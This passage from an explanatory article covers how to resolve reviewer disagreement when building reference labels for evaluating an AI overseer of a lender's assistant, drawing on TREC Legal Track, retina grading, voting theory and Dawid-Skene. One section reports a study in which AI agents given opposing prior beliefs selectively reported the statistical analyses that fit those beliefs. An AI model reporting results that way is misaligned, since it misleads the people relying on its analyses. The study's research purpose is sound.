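In law, it also matters who makes the choices. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six decisions behind any benchmark, from defining the task to deciding how much to publish, and argues that all six depend on the incentives and abilities of the institution in charge. Vendors of legal AI gain from narrow tasks and from samples that make their products look good. Law firms know how people use the tools, but they compete with each other and have reason to keep results private.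 Academics have the technical skill but rarely see real usage, and public bodies have a suitable mandate but lack the expertise. The paper cites an academic study in which a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of queries. The company responded that its internal tests showed an error rate of 10%. Different test questions may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot tell because the company did not publish its test.

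Guha and colleagues add that legal labels depend on place and time. The correct answer to a question about eviction can vary by county and change with the law, whereas whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. A legal label should therefore specify a jurisdiction and a date. The lender also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the policy and pays the attorneys, and a lenient standard makes its assistant look better. If it wants an overseer that detects unlawful answers, it should not substitute its own policy for the law.

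### How many splits are plain mistakes

Even if people construct all standards, most disagreements might still be careless errors in applying them. Grossman and Cormack tested this, expecting most disputed documents to be ambiguous, and found that most were not.

Grossman and Cormack took their material from TREC's 2009 Legal Track, which posed seven mock requests for documents. Law students and contract attorneys first labelled 49,285 documents. Participating teams could appeal any label, and for each request a senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, wrote the guidelines and decided the appeals. The teams appealed 2,976 labels, and the authorities overturned 2,652 (89%). Grossman and Cormack sampled up to 50 overturned labels of each kind for each request, about 620 in all. For each request, one of them read every sampled document against the request and the guidelines, and marked it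 clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive, or arguable, meaning that informed and reasonable people might differ.

| Authority changed the label to | Authority clearly right | Arguable | Authority clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Not responsive | 89% | 3% | 8% |

In nearly nine cases out of ten, the first reviewer had made a clear mistake. One had accepted a message about baseball as matching a request about football. Another had taken the phrase "rip it to shreds" to mean shredding documents. In one of the arguable cases, an email discussed deleting redundant copies of some credit approval lists, and neither the request nor the guidelines made clear whether that counted as destroying documents.

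These results are strong evidence against treating every split as a difference of opinion, but they probably overstate the share of errors the lender should expect. The sample contained only successful appeals, and an authority is more likely to overturn a blatant mistake than a close call. Grossman and Cormack point out that TREC had also oversampled documents on which the teams' results conflicted, which would have the opposite effect. Both effects are plausible, and the study did not examine the 324 appeals that failed. The shares also varied by request. Of the documents the authority moved to "responsive" for a request about a type of commodity transaction, 20% were arguable.

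The small "arguable" shares in the table are also less secure than they look, because one person decided what counted as arguable. For one request, about the destruction of documents, Grossman had been the Topic Authority and Cormack did the later reading. Cormack found nine of the sampled documents arguable and thought Grossman clearly wrong on a tenth. Grossman then judged these ten again without seeing any earlier labels. She repeated her original decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. Only one of those two was among Cormack's nine. The ten were the most doubtful documents in the sample, so they are weak evidence of her overall error rate. But they do show that two experts who had worked closely together disagreed about which documents were arguable.

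Difficult cases seem to explain more of the disagreement over the French court decisions. Floro and colleagues used an AI model to filter pairs of passages and articles, keeping those it classified as showing that the court had applied the article. Two legal experts disagreed on 339 of the 1,015 filtered pairs they labelled, but on only 2 of 100 pairs that the model had rejected. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since the experts and instructions were the same for both sets. More likely, the filter selected a higher proportion of passages in which fact is hard to separate from law.

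### Finding the cause of a split

The lender can run four checks on its own contested cases. It should mix in some uncontested cases so that the attorneys can't tell which labels are in dispute.

The first check is a blind re-review, in which each attorney labels the case again a few weeks later without seeing any earlier label. If one attorney's label changes and the split disappears, the original label may have been a slip. It may also have been a close call, because someone torn between two readings will not always choose the same one. The state archivist's inconsistent repeat labels could have had either cause.

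Written reasons help to separate mistakes from differences over what the rule requires. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a taxonomy that divides the causes of disagreement into sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and an attorney's reason often shows which one applies. An attorney who writes "Nothing in the answer is false" is giving a view about what the rule requires, while one who writes "This loan has no other charges" has not seen the contract or has misread it.

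*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) combined written reasons with a second look. Four reviewers labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said they could cost as much as $5. One reviewer had chosen "true", one "false" and two "open". On the second look, the reviewers who had chosen "true" and "false" rejected their own explanations, so only "open" remained.

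On 37.6% of the pairs, at least one label lost all its support because the reviewers who had chosen it rejected their own explanations. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed explanations that the reviewers who wrote them had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that most of the other reviewers accepted. Removing rejected labels tends to raise agreement in any case, and some reviewers may have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them. Even so, the procedure found many errors that had looked like differences of opinion, and it left genuine variation, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair after the self-check.

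Reviewers can give different answers without disagreeing, because some differences are errors and sometimes more than one answer is right. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, the reviewers sorted their differences by cause. They had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted all of them as right, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from different interpretations of the comment.

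Reviewers may also be judging different parts of the same answer. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, had two legal experts evaluate 150 answers to questions about contracts. The experts first scored each answer as a whole on a five-point scale. They also evaluated the answers split into separate points by a language model, tagging each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adding any that were missing. With the split answers, agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 (115 answers to 132), but agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54 (80 answers to 81).

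The gain on correctness may not all come from the splitting, because the tags also replaced the five-point scale and most of the answers were fully correct. The contrast with relevance is still informative, because experts looking at the same point could usually check whether it was correct against the contract, but not whether it mattered to the person asking. On the lender's contested answer, all three attorneys can likewise agree that there are no upfront fees and that the answer leaves out the early-repayment charge. They disagree about whether leaving it out makes the answer misleading, and splitting the answer further won't resolve that.

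For the third check, the lender counts splits by reviewer and by clause. If one attorney is stricter on every kind of answer, that strictness is the likely cause, as it was for the two outlying reviewers in *AIReg-Bench*. If many attorneys split over the same clause, its wording is probably unclear. The French data contain both kinds of split. One expert thought the court had applied the article in 67% of pairs and the other in 50%. If they had differed only in strictness, they would have disagreed on 173 pairs, but they disagreed on 339, so strictness could account for at most about half of the disagreement.

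A third expert decided the disputed pairs and classified 43.4% of them as passages that only described facts or a party's claims. This suggests an unclear boundary, although a proper test would also compare how often the experts split on other kinds of passage. The published counts imply that the third expert rejected 240 of the 256 pairs that only the lenient expert had accepted and 74 of the 83 that only the stricter one had accepted. Because the third expert rejected nearly everything in dispute, their 73.5% agreement with the stricter colleague is weak support for that colleague's judgment.

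Strictness can also vary with the clause. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019), nine lawyers highlighted five types of provision in 50 contracts. They mostly agreed on where the relevant text was, but less on how much of it to include. The counts and average lengths of their highlights imply that one lawyer highlighted about a third more text than a colleague for one type of provision and about 30% less for another. No single correction for strictness would fix both differences, so the lender should compare its attorneys clause by clause.

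The last check is to clarify the standard and measure again on new cases. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a version of this, in which about 50 pilot cases exposed gaps in the guidelines before five reviewers labelled the full set. The paper argues that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreements, because the five reviewers each chose a different label only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, since an unclear rule usually splits reviewers between two labels rather than five.

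Longer instructions may not help either. Webber had two high-school students label documents for the same document-destruction request that Grossman had overseen. Their kappa was 0.519 when they had only the one-sentence request and 0.528 when they had five pages of detailed guidelines. *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), the published version of the experiment, reports no significant increase in the students' agreement with each other or with the official labels.

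When the students reviewed the documents again together, their kappa with each other rose to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the official labels ended between 0.67 and 0.69. On the documents they had first labelled from the short request, one student had started at 0.454 and the other at 0.710, so the second ended slightly further from the official labels. Webber suggests that one student may have adopted the other's view. The experiment was small, with two students and one request, but it gives the lender a reason to check revised labels against its chosen target as well as against each other.

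### When both sides survive review

Even when a split survives all four checks and colleagues accept the reasons on both sides, it can be a mistake to conclude that both labels are right. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show why in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave AI agents identical data and questions but opposing prior beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increased support, and agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it reduced support. The agents tried different statistical models and tended to report the ones that suited their beliefs.

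Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training read summaries of 40 of the analyses without knowing that AI had produced them. Three reviewers judged each one, and a majority found no major error in 31 of the 40. Those 31 included analyses from both sides of each question. An AI reviewer passed 137 of all 160 analyses.

Defensible analyses can still be wrong. Miao and colleagues also ran the immigration question on data they had shuffled so that immigration had no relationship to attitudes, and the two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions. Approval by a majority of the experts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and their AC1 was 0.30, which implies that two reviewers agreed on roughly 60% of analyses. Two people passing 69% at random would agree on 57%. Three such random reviewers would approve 77% of analyses by majority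 vote, and the real reviewers approved 78%. The experts seldom found a major error, and they agreed on which analyses had one only slightly more often than chance.

How the lender should handle two defensible labels depends on what the label is meant to represent. If it is meant to represent a fact or a future ruling, the correct label is still unknown, and the lender should record the case as unresolved. If it is meant to represent the spread of competent opinion, the split is the correct label, provided the panel is competent.

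| What the checks find | Remedy |
|---|---|
| An attorney reverses the label, and the written reason reveals an oversight | Correct the label |
| An attorney lacked a document or a fact | Supply it and have the attorney label the case again |
| Attorneys judged different parts of the answer | Split the answer into points and label each one |
| One attorney is stricter on every clause | Retrain the attorney or adjust for severity |
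| Splits cluster on one clause, and the reasons give different readings | Ask the authority for a ruling, add it to the standard and relabel |
| Both readings survive a clearer standard, and no authority has ruled | Keep the split on record, as a soft label if opinion is the target |

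## Having disputed labels decided by a senior reviewer or a panel

Once a team has corrected slips and supplied missing facts, someone has to decide the cases still in dispute. A third reviewer can break the tie, a senior expert can have the final say, the reviewers can talk until they agree, or people who object to a label can appeal to a named authority. These procedures also differ in what the adjudicator sees before deciding. An adjudicator who sees the earlier labels tends to defer to them, and one who reads the reviewers' written reasons tends to side with whoever argues best. Seeing an AI model's verdict can bias the adjudicator towards it, which is a problem when the label will later be used to test that same model.

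### A third reviewer who breaks the tie

In the simplest procedure, two attorneys label every answer independently, and a third labels only the answers on which they disagree. If the label is yes or no, the third attorney necessarily agrees with one of the first two, so the result is the same as a majority vote of all three. The third attorney reads far fewer answers this way.

As in the earlier checks, the lender should mix in some undisputed answers and hide the earlier labels from the third attorney, who might otherwise side with a respected colleague on a close call. The lender should also hide the overseer's verdict, because if the third attorney leans towards it, the overseer's test score rises even though the overseer is no better. The senior attorneys in *Beyond the Bar* could see both the earlier labels and an AI tool's output.

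Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026), in *AEGIX PULSE*, had a third reviewer settle disputed labels in a test of their company's system for writing social media posts. Two reviewers first scored 240 drafts from 1 to 5 on several qualities and marked any violations of the instructions. Their scores differed by two points or more 129 times, and they disagreed 120 times about whether there was a violation. The third reviewer judged the 201 disputed drafts left after removing duplicates, without seeing the earlier scores or those of a language model judge. The third reviewer's score replaced the original two wherever they differed by two points or more, and the third reviewer's decision settled every disputed violation.

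The original reviewers agreed no better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0 on both qualities for which the paper reports it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication did not make those ratings more reliable. It mostly replaced two people's inconsistent judgments with one person's, since at least 84% of the drafts went to the third reviewer. The final human scores pointed in the opposite direction from the language model judge's on three of the study's four comparisons, although all the human results were compatible with no effect. These data cannot show whether the model or the third reviewer was wrong. With agreement this low, a team would do better to rewrite the reviewers' instructions and start again than to adjudicate most of the set.

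### A senior expert with the final say

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a fuller procedure, which Forum AI used to build an AI judge of answers about the news. They first interviewed senior practitioners about how they evaluated particular AI outputs, and a small internal group turned the interviews into written editorial standards. Other experts, most of whom had not helped to write the standards, then labelled AI answers without seeing one another's labels, and a senior expert decided the label whenever they disagreed.

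When experts kept disagreeing about the same standard, the team took this as a sign that its definition or rating scale was unclear and revised it. The team aimed for agreement of at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. Other disagreements arose because reasonable experts "simply disagree at a deep level". These go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it cannot agree. Once the labelling protocol was final, the team adjusted the AI judge to fit the experts' labels without changing the standards.

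On new test cases, two experts reached an alpha of 0.83 when sorting sources into six types, 0.72 when deciding whether an answer was politically neutral, and 0.65, just short of the target, when deciding which way a non-neutral answer leaned. For whether a source was state-controlled, alpha was 0.93 on the set used to develop the judge and 0.69 on the test set. The test figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.52 to 0.83) because few test sources were state-controlled. The AI judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for political lean. On the contested cases, these F1 scores measure the judge's agreement with the senior expert who settled them.

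When the lender adds a ruling to its written standard, for example that answers about fees must mention early-repayment charges, it has to recheck every answer its attorneys labelled under the old wording, including those they all agreed on.

Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single final label hides ambiguity that may matter, and that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets for the judge. The lender can easily address the first problem by storing the original labels and reasons with the ruling.

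### Discussion until everyone agrees

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested discussion as a way to settle disagreements between doctors grading photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The five grades are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Three retina specialists graded every image independently, then reviewed the images they had disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

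By that consensus, 210 of the 1,813 usable test images showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists had individually caught 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of these cases. A majority vote of their original grades would have caught 185 (88.1%), and the specialists identified the other 25 only through discussion. In 22 of those 25, the majority had originally seen no disease, so no voting rule that follows the majority could have caught them. Because the specialists discussed only disputed images, at least one of them must have seen something in each of the 22 and eventually persuaded the others.

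A group can settle such a case by pointing to something in the image. Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist explain all 193 differences. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% were disputes over whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Similarly, an attorney can settle a dispute by showing colleagues the early-repayment clause in a loan contract.

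Some of the changes were not corrections of this kind. The specialists found that the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, so they agreed on more precise ones, and they said afterwards that they had been stricter than in everyday practice. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 images and raised it on 97 of them. Both spotting missed lesions and adopting a stricter standard would raise grades. The study also has no independent measure of the truth, because the same three specialists produced both the consensus and the original grades judged against it.

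The choice of labels affected how much a model appeared to improve. A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, an improved model raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.986 on the majority labels, and from 0.942 to 0.986 on the consensus labels. For mild or worse disease, sharper input images raised the AUC by only about one percentage point on the majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 on the consensus labels. A team using only the majority labels could have concluded that the sharper images were hardly worth using.

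Discussion exposes reviewers to one another's confidence and rank as well as to the evidence. The two students in Webber's experiment reached nearly perfect agreement by reviewing documents together, but one student's labels ended up slightly further from the official ones. The lender should therefore collect independent labels before any discussion, as the retina study did, and keep them. It can then see who changed their mind and whether the same attorney always wins. Having the attorneys exchange anonymous written reasons before they meet would also reduce the influence of rank.

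### Appeal to a named authority

At TREC's 2009 Legal Track, the senior lawyers who served as Topic Authorities upheld nearly nine in ten appeals against reviewers' labels. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes the process. Each competing team could consult the authority for up to ten hours about what a request covered. After the first reviewers had labelled a sample, the teams received all the labels for their requests and could contest any they thought wrong by explaining why in writing, and the authority's decision was final.

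The authority therefore read arguments from teams that stood to gain from the ruling. In 2008 the appeals were also not anonymised. TREC Legal Track's *Interactive Task Guidelines* (2009) introduced a step that merged the appeals and removed the teams' identities, to prevent even unintentional bias. This kept the authority from favouring a particular team, but the written grounds still came from the side that wanted the label changed.

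Who chooses the cases matters at least as much. The teams appealed labels that conflicted with their own results, so every successful appeal brought the reference labels closer to the results of the team that filed it. Hedin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of its conflicts a team appealed and the share of the possible F1 improvement it obtained. They note that teams with a better grasp of the authority's views may have been better at both finding documents and winning appeals. The high success rates, from 73% to 99% for each set of results with any appeals, support this. Even so, two equally good teams could get different scores because only one had time to appeal.

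Labels that nobody appealed counted as correct. For a request about contacts with financial analysts, one of the two teams filed no appeals, and the other contested less than a quarter of the labels that conflicted with its results. Nearly all of that team's appeals succeeded, so the organisers concluded that many more errors probably remained and declared the scores for that request unreliable.

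Appeals did expose one serious failure. A reviewer for a request about commodity transactions had marked 64% of a 501-document batch relevant, compared with an average of 9% for the other batches. The reviewer may have been looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests. The organisers discarded the batch. Since documents were assigned to batches at random, comparing the batches' flag rates would have revealed the problem before anyone appealed.

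In the TREC Legal Track's *Reflections of the Topic Authorities*, the seven lawyers who served as authorities wrote that their view of relevance became more refined as the review went on, and that some teams' appeals didn't reflect refinements the lawyers had given to other teams. An early ruling may therefore conflict with a later one, so an authority should log each ruling with its reason, share it with everyone who labels, and revisit earlier cases when the interpretation changes.

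At the lender, the team that builds the assistant would have a reason to appeal violations but not clearances. Even if every ruling were correct, the reference labels would become too lenient, because only mistakes against the assistant would be corrected. Compliance staff would need the right to appeal clearances. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed an alternative that does not depend on anyone's incentives. The authority checks a sample of the labels, and the organisers estimate error rates from the results.

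### Errors in the cases everyone agrees on

None of these procedures checks undisputed labels, some of which are wrong. Suppose two attorneys label every loan answer independently and each is right 85% of the time. They are both right on 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, of answers. They disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%, and are both wrong on 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. An adjudicator who reads only the disputed answers never sees that 2.25%.

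If *D* is the share of answers on which the attorneys disagree, *W* the share on which both are wrong, and *a* the adjudicator's accuracy on the splits, then

$$\text{share of final labels that are wrong} = W + D(1-a)$$

| Adjudicator's accuracy on the splits | Final labels that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25% |
| 95% | 3.5% |
| 85% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 15% |

If an adjudicator settles disputed answers by coin toss, 15% of the labels will be wrong, exactly as many as with one attorney working alone. The adjudicator's accuracy on the disputed answers is therefore what matters, and these tend to be the harder cases. A senior attorney who is right on 95% of all answers may do much worse on them.

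The 2.25% also depends on the attorneys making independent mistakes. Adding their error rates, $e_1$ and $e_2$, counts each split once and each shared mistake twice, so

$$W = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - D}{2}$$

If both attorneys' error rates stay at 15%, the share of answers they both get wrong rises by one percentage point for every two-point fall in disagreement. Suppose early-repayment charges decide the correct label for 5% of answers, and both attorneys always overlook them. If each is still right on 85% of answers overall, and their other mistakes are independent, they disagree on 17.9% of answers and are both wrong on about 6.1%. The lender would have fewer disagreements to adjudicate, but even perfect adjudication would leave almost three times as many wrong labels as it would if all the attorneys' mistakes were independent.

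The only way to find these errors is to check a random sample of the unanimous cases. In the example with independent mistakes, about 3% of unanimous labels are wrong, so a sample of 300 should contain about 9 errors. In the example with the shared oversight, it should contain about 22. If a careful check of 300 finds none, the true rate is probably below 1%. The person checking must not be prone to the same oversight as the attorneys, so an outside specialist is better than a colleague who attended the same training. The lender should also sample unanimous violations and unanimous clearances separately, because a single sample would contain few of the rare violations.

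Rechecking only the unanimous labels that the overseer disputes finds errors efficiently. But like the TREC appeals, it can only raise the overseer's score, because nobody looks at the cases where the overseer and both attorneys made the same mistake.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) offers some evidence that agreed verdicts need checking. The study used a text-matching program and two AI judges to score twelve language models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall reviewed 64 answers on which the available scoring methods had not disagreed and upheld 89.1% of the verdicts; the other seven looked wrong. The sample deliberately covered several types of case equally, so the 11% that looked wrong is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Automated scorers may also share more mistakes than attorneys do.

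Adjudication sometimes reveals which agreed cases also need review. The retina specialists discovered that some of them had been counting deposits that were too far from the centre of the retina as a sign of macular edema, a related condition. They then reassessed every image that might show macular edema, including the undisputed ones.

### How far to trust the adjudicator

Most of Pall's review concerned disputes between the two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller phi4-mini. Pall decided 174 of these and sided with Gemini on 56.9%. To check whether this reflected one person's reading, two acquaintances independently decided 62 of the same disputes, without knowing which model had written the answer or what the judges and the other adjudicator had decided. On these 62, one acquaintance sided with Gemini on 51.6%, the other on 53.2%, and Pall on 51.6%, and each sided with phi4-mini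 on the rest. By these readings, letting either AI judge settle the disputes would have been little better than choosing at random.

The two acquaintances agreed on 51 of the 62 disputes, or 82%, whereas two people guessing would agree on about half, so the near-even split does not mean that they were guessing. They made opposite decisions on the other 11, even though their totals were similar. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 82% agreement implies that each was right about 90% of the time. They agreed on only 62.5% of questions about dates and the order of events. Neither was a specialist, although the passages supplied with the questions were supposed to contain the answers. The lender can estimate its adjudicator's accuracy in the same way by giving a sample of its split cases to a second adjudicator. If both adjudicators have the same blind spot, the estimate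 will be too high.

One objection to giving a senior person the last word is that senior people aren't always more accurate. In the retina study, two of the three specialists caught slightly less of the moderate or worse disease than any of the three general ophthalmologists, who caught between 74.9% and 76.4%, even though the reference was the specialists' own consensus. The specialists raised fewer false alarms on the whole, so their training may still have helped. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A head of compliance may have decades of practice but seldom learns how a court would have ruled on a particular answer.

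The objection doesn't apply when the label is supposed to match the adjudicator's ruling, as with the lender's internal policy. In other cases, the lender can test the adjudicator by mixing in answers that a court or regulator has already ruled on. It can also repeat some cases after a few weeks to measure consistency. Grossman reversed three of her ten most doubtful rulings when she reviewed them again, so a team should expect some reversals even from a capable adjudicator.

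A single adjudicator's strictness can also become the standard. If reviewers split on 25.5% of answers, an adjudicator who calls 80% of those answers violations produces a reference set with 15 percentage points more violations than one who calls 20% of them violations. The third expert on the French court decisions influenced the labels in this way by rejecting 314 of the 339 disputed pairs. If the organisation has authorised someone to set its policy, it may want that person's strictness in the labels. If the aim is to predict a court or represent professional opinion, the lender should rotate adjudicators, assign them disputed answers at random, and compare how often each one finds a violation. A panel is safer for the cases that matter most, although its members need to decide independently before they discuss them.

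The remaining objection is the expert time required, which is easy to overstate for tie-breaking. For 1,000 answers, two attorneys and an adjudicator who reads only the answers they disagree on make about 2,255 readings, compared with 3,000 if three attorneys read everything. Checking 300 of the answers the two attorneys agree on brings the total to 2,555. Discussion takes more expert time because several experts must take part at once, and a senior authority's time is the hardest to get.

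A team can save that time by adjudicating the test set and leaving most of the training labels as they are, since scattered errors do less harm in training than in a test used to decide whether to deploy the overseer. Krause and colleagues trained their model on about 1.67 million images without adjudicated grades. They used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose settings such as image resolution, and a separate adjudicated set for the final test. They credit the 3,737 images with much of the model's improvement, but they also changed its design and enlarged the training data, so the study does not show how much adjudication contributed.

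## Combining reviewers' votes into one label

Aggregation uses only the labels a team already has, so it adds almost no work, whereas adjudication takes an expert's time for every disputed case. The simplest aggregation rules treat every reviewer as equally reliable, while more elaborate ones estimate each reviewer's reliability. Whether the elaborate rules improve on a simple vote depends mostly on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

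### Majority vote, medians and ties

Majority vote is the most common rule. Klie and colleagues surveyed papers that introduced text datasets and found that about a third of those that could have combined labels reported using majority vote. Nearly half did not make clear how they had combined their labels.

An even number of reviewers can tie. Some teams discard tied cases, which removes the hardest answers from the test and makes the overseer look better than it is. Others toss a coin, but if reviewers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, four reviewers with a coin toss for 2–2 splits are exactly as accurate as three, so the fourth adds no accuracy. Asking one more reviewer is better than either.

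With more than two labels, the most popular one may not reflect what most reviewers think. Suppose two attorneys choose "misleading statement", two choose "missing disclosure" and three choose "no violation". "No violation" wins, although four of the seven found a violation. The lender can avoid this by asking whether there is a violation before asking what kind.

The result can also depend on whether the attorneys vote on the overall verdict or on each point separately. Suppose a violation requires both that an answer omits a charge and that the omission would affect the customer's decision. One attorney accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Two of the three therefore vote "no violation". But each point has a 2–1 majority, so voting point by point produces a violation. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and a team that splits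 answers into points needs to decide beforehand which vote counts.

For ratings, the usual counterpart of majority vote is the median. The credit-scoring excerpt rated 1, 5 and 5 has a median of 5 and a mean of 3.67, a rating no reviewer gave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to AI development, suggests medians for setting numerical thresholds collectively because they limit the influence of outliers and of people who exaggerate to sway the result. But a median also hides an outlier who has noticed something the others missed, since ratings of 1, 5 and 5 produce the same label as three 5s.

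### When a majority is more accurate than its members

The mathematical case for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose three attorneys are each right on 80% of answers and make independent mistakes. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

For any odd number *n* of reviewers who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

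$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With five attorneys, this comes to 94.2%. As the panel grows, it approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half.

Both halves of the theorem matter, because an attorney who is right 80% of the time overall may be right much less often on certain answers. Suppose a quarter of the answers are misleading, for example because the problem is buried in the contract, and each attorney is right on 35% of those and 95% of the rest. The average is still 80%. The table compares this case with one where the attorneys' mistakes are fully independent and one where they are identical.

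| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | A quarter of answers mislead most reviewers | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.8% | 80% |
| Very many | near 100% | near 75% | 80% |

In the middle column, adding attorneys corrects individual mistakes on the ordinary answers but makes the wrong label more likely on the misleading ones. Five attorneys do slightly worse than three, and a very large panel does worse than one attorney alone.

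Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) found signs of this problem among language models in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* Nine models, seven of them more than a year old, read the titles and abstracts of 34,528 papers and decided whether each belonged in a given literature review. They were right about 87% of the time on average, but only 12% of the papers belonged, so rejecting every paper would have been right 88% of the time. The models missed about half of the papers that belonged. Yet they largely agreed with each other, with an average agreement (AC1) of 0.864 between pairs of models, and Huotala and colleagues conclude that combining their decisions would bring little improvement.

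With so few positives, a high AC1 is weak evidence of shared mistakes, but the published error rates allow a better check. If the models' mistakes had been independent, two typical models would have agreed on about 80% of the papers, but an AC1 of 0.864 implies about 90% agreement. Some of the apparent shared mistakes may be errors in the reference labels, which Huotala and colleagues acknowledge are probably not all correct.

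The lender can run the same check on its attorneys if it has a sample of answers with trustworthy labels. Two attorneys who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of answers if their mistakes are independent. If they agree far more often, a majority vote will help less than the theorem predicts.

### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

Majority vote gives a careless reviewer the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each reviewer's error rates together, without an answer key. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) notes that many researchers still use it as the baseline for newer methods.

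The model assumes that every answer *j* has an unobserved true label, and that a share π of answers are violations. Reviewer *i* flags a real violation with probability $s_i$, the reviewer's sensitivity, and clears a non-violating answer with probability $c_i$, the specificity. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if reviewer *i* flags answer *j* and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with a rough guess at $p_j$, the probability that answer *j* is a violation, usually the share of reviewers who flagged it. It then alternates between two steps.

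One step treats the current probabilities as correct and uses them to estimate the share of violations and everyone's error rates:

$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j p_j, \qquad s_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,y_{ij}}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_j (1-p_j)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

So an attorney's sensitivity is the share of probable violations that the attorney flagged. The other step treats these error rates as correct and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability for each answer:

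$$p_j = \frac{\pi A_j}{\pi A_j + (1-\pi) B_j}$$

$$A_j = \prod_i s_i^{\,y_{ij}}(1-s_i)^{1-y_{ij}}, \qquad B_j = \prod_i (1-c_i)^{y_{ij}}\,c_i^{\,1-y_{ij}}$$

$A_j$ is the probability of the observed votes if the answer is "violation", and $B_j$ is their probability if the answer is "lawful". The steps repeat until the results stabilize. For example, *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) stops when the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the votes, changes by less than one millionth.

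The result can overturn a majority. Suppose 10% of the lender's answers are violations. Two attorneys flag readily, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. The other is more careful, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. Both ready flaggers flag an answer and the careful attorney clears it, so the majority label is "violation". The model's probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1)}{0.1 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.9 \times (0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95)} = \frac{0.0081}{0.1449} \approx 0.056$$

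or about 6%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, this pattern of votes would occur about 8 times among the 100 violations and 137 times among the 900 lawful answers. If the careful attorney had flagged the answer too, the probability would have been 91%.

That 6% is the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is a violation, whereas a soft label would be two thirds. The model assumes that every answer has one true label, so it cannot represent two acceptable readings of an unclear rule, and it treats any vote that differs from its estimated label as an error.

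It also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true label, which is why the formulas multiply the reviewers' probabilities together. In the worked example, the second ready flagger's vote therefore counts as new evidence. If both ready flaggers had attended the same training and flagged for the same mistaken reason, the second vote would add little.

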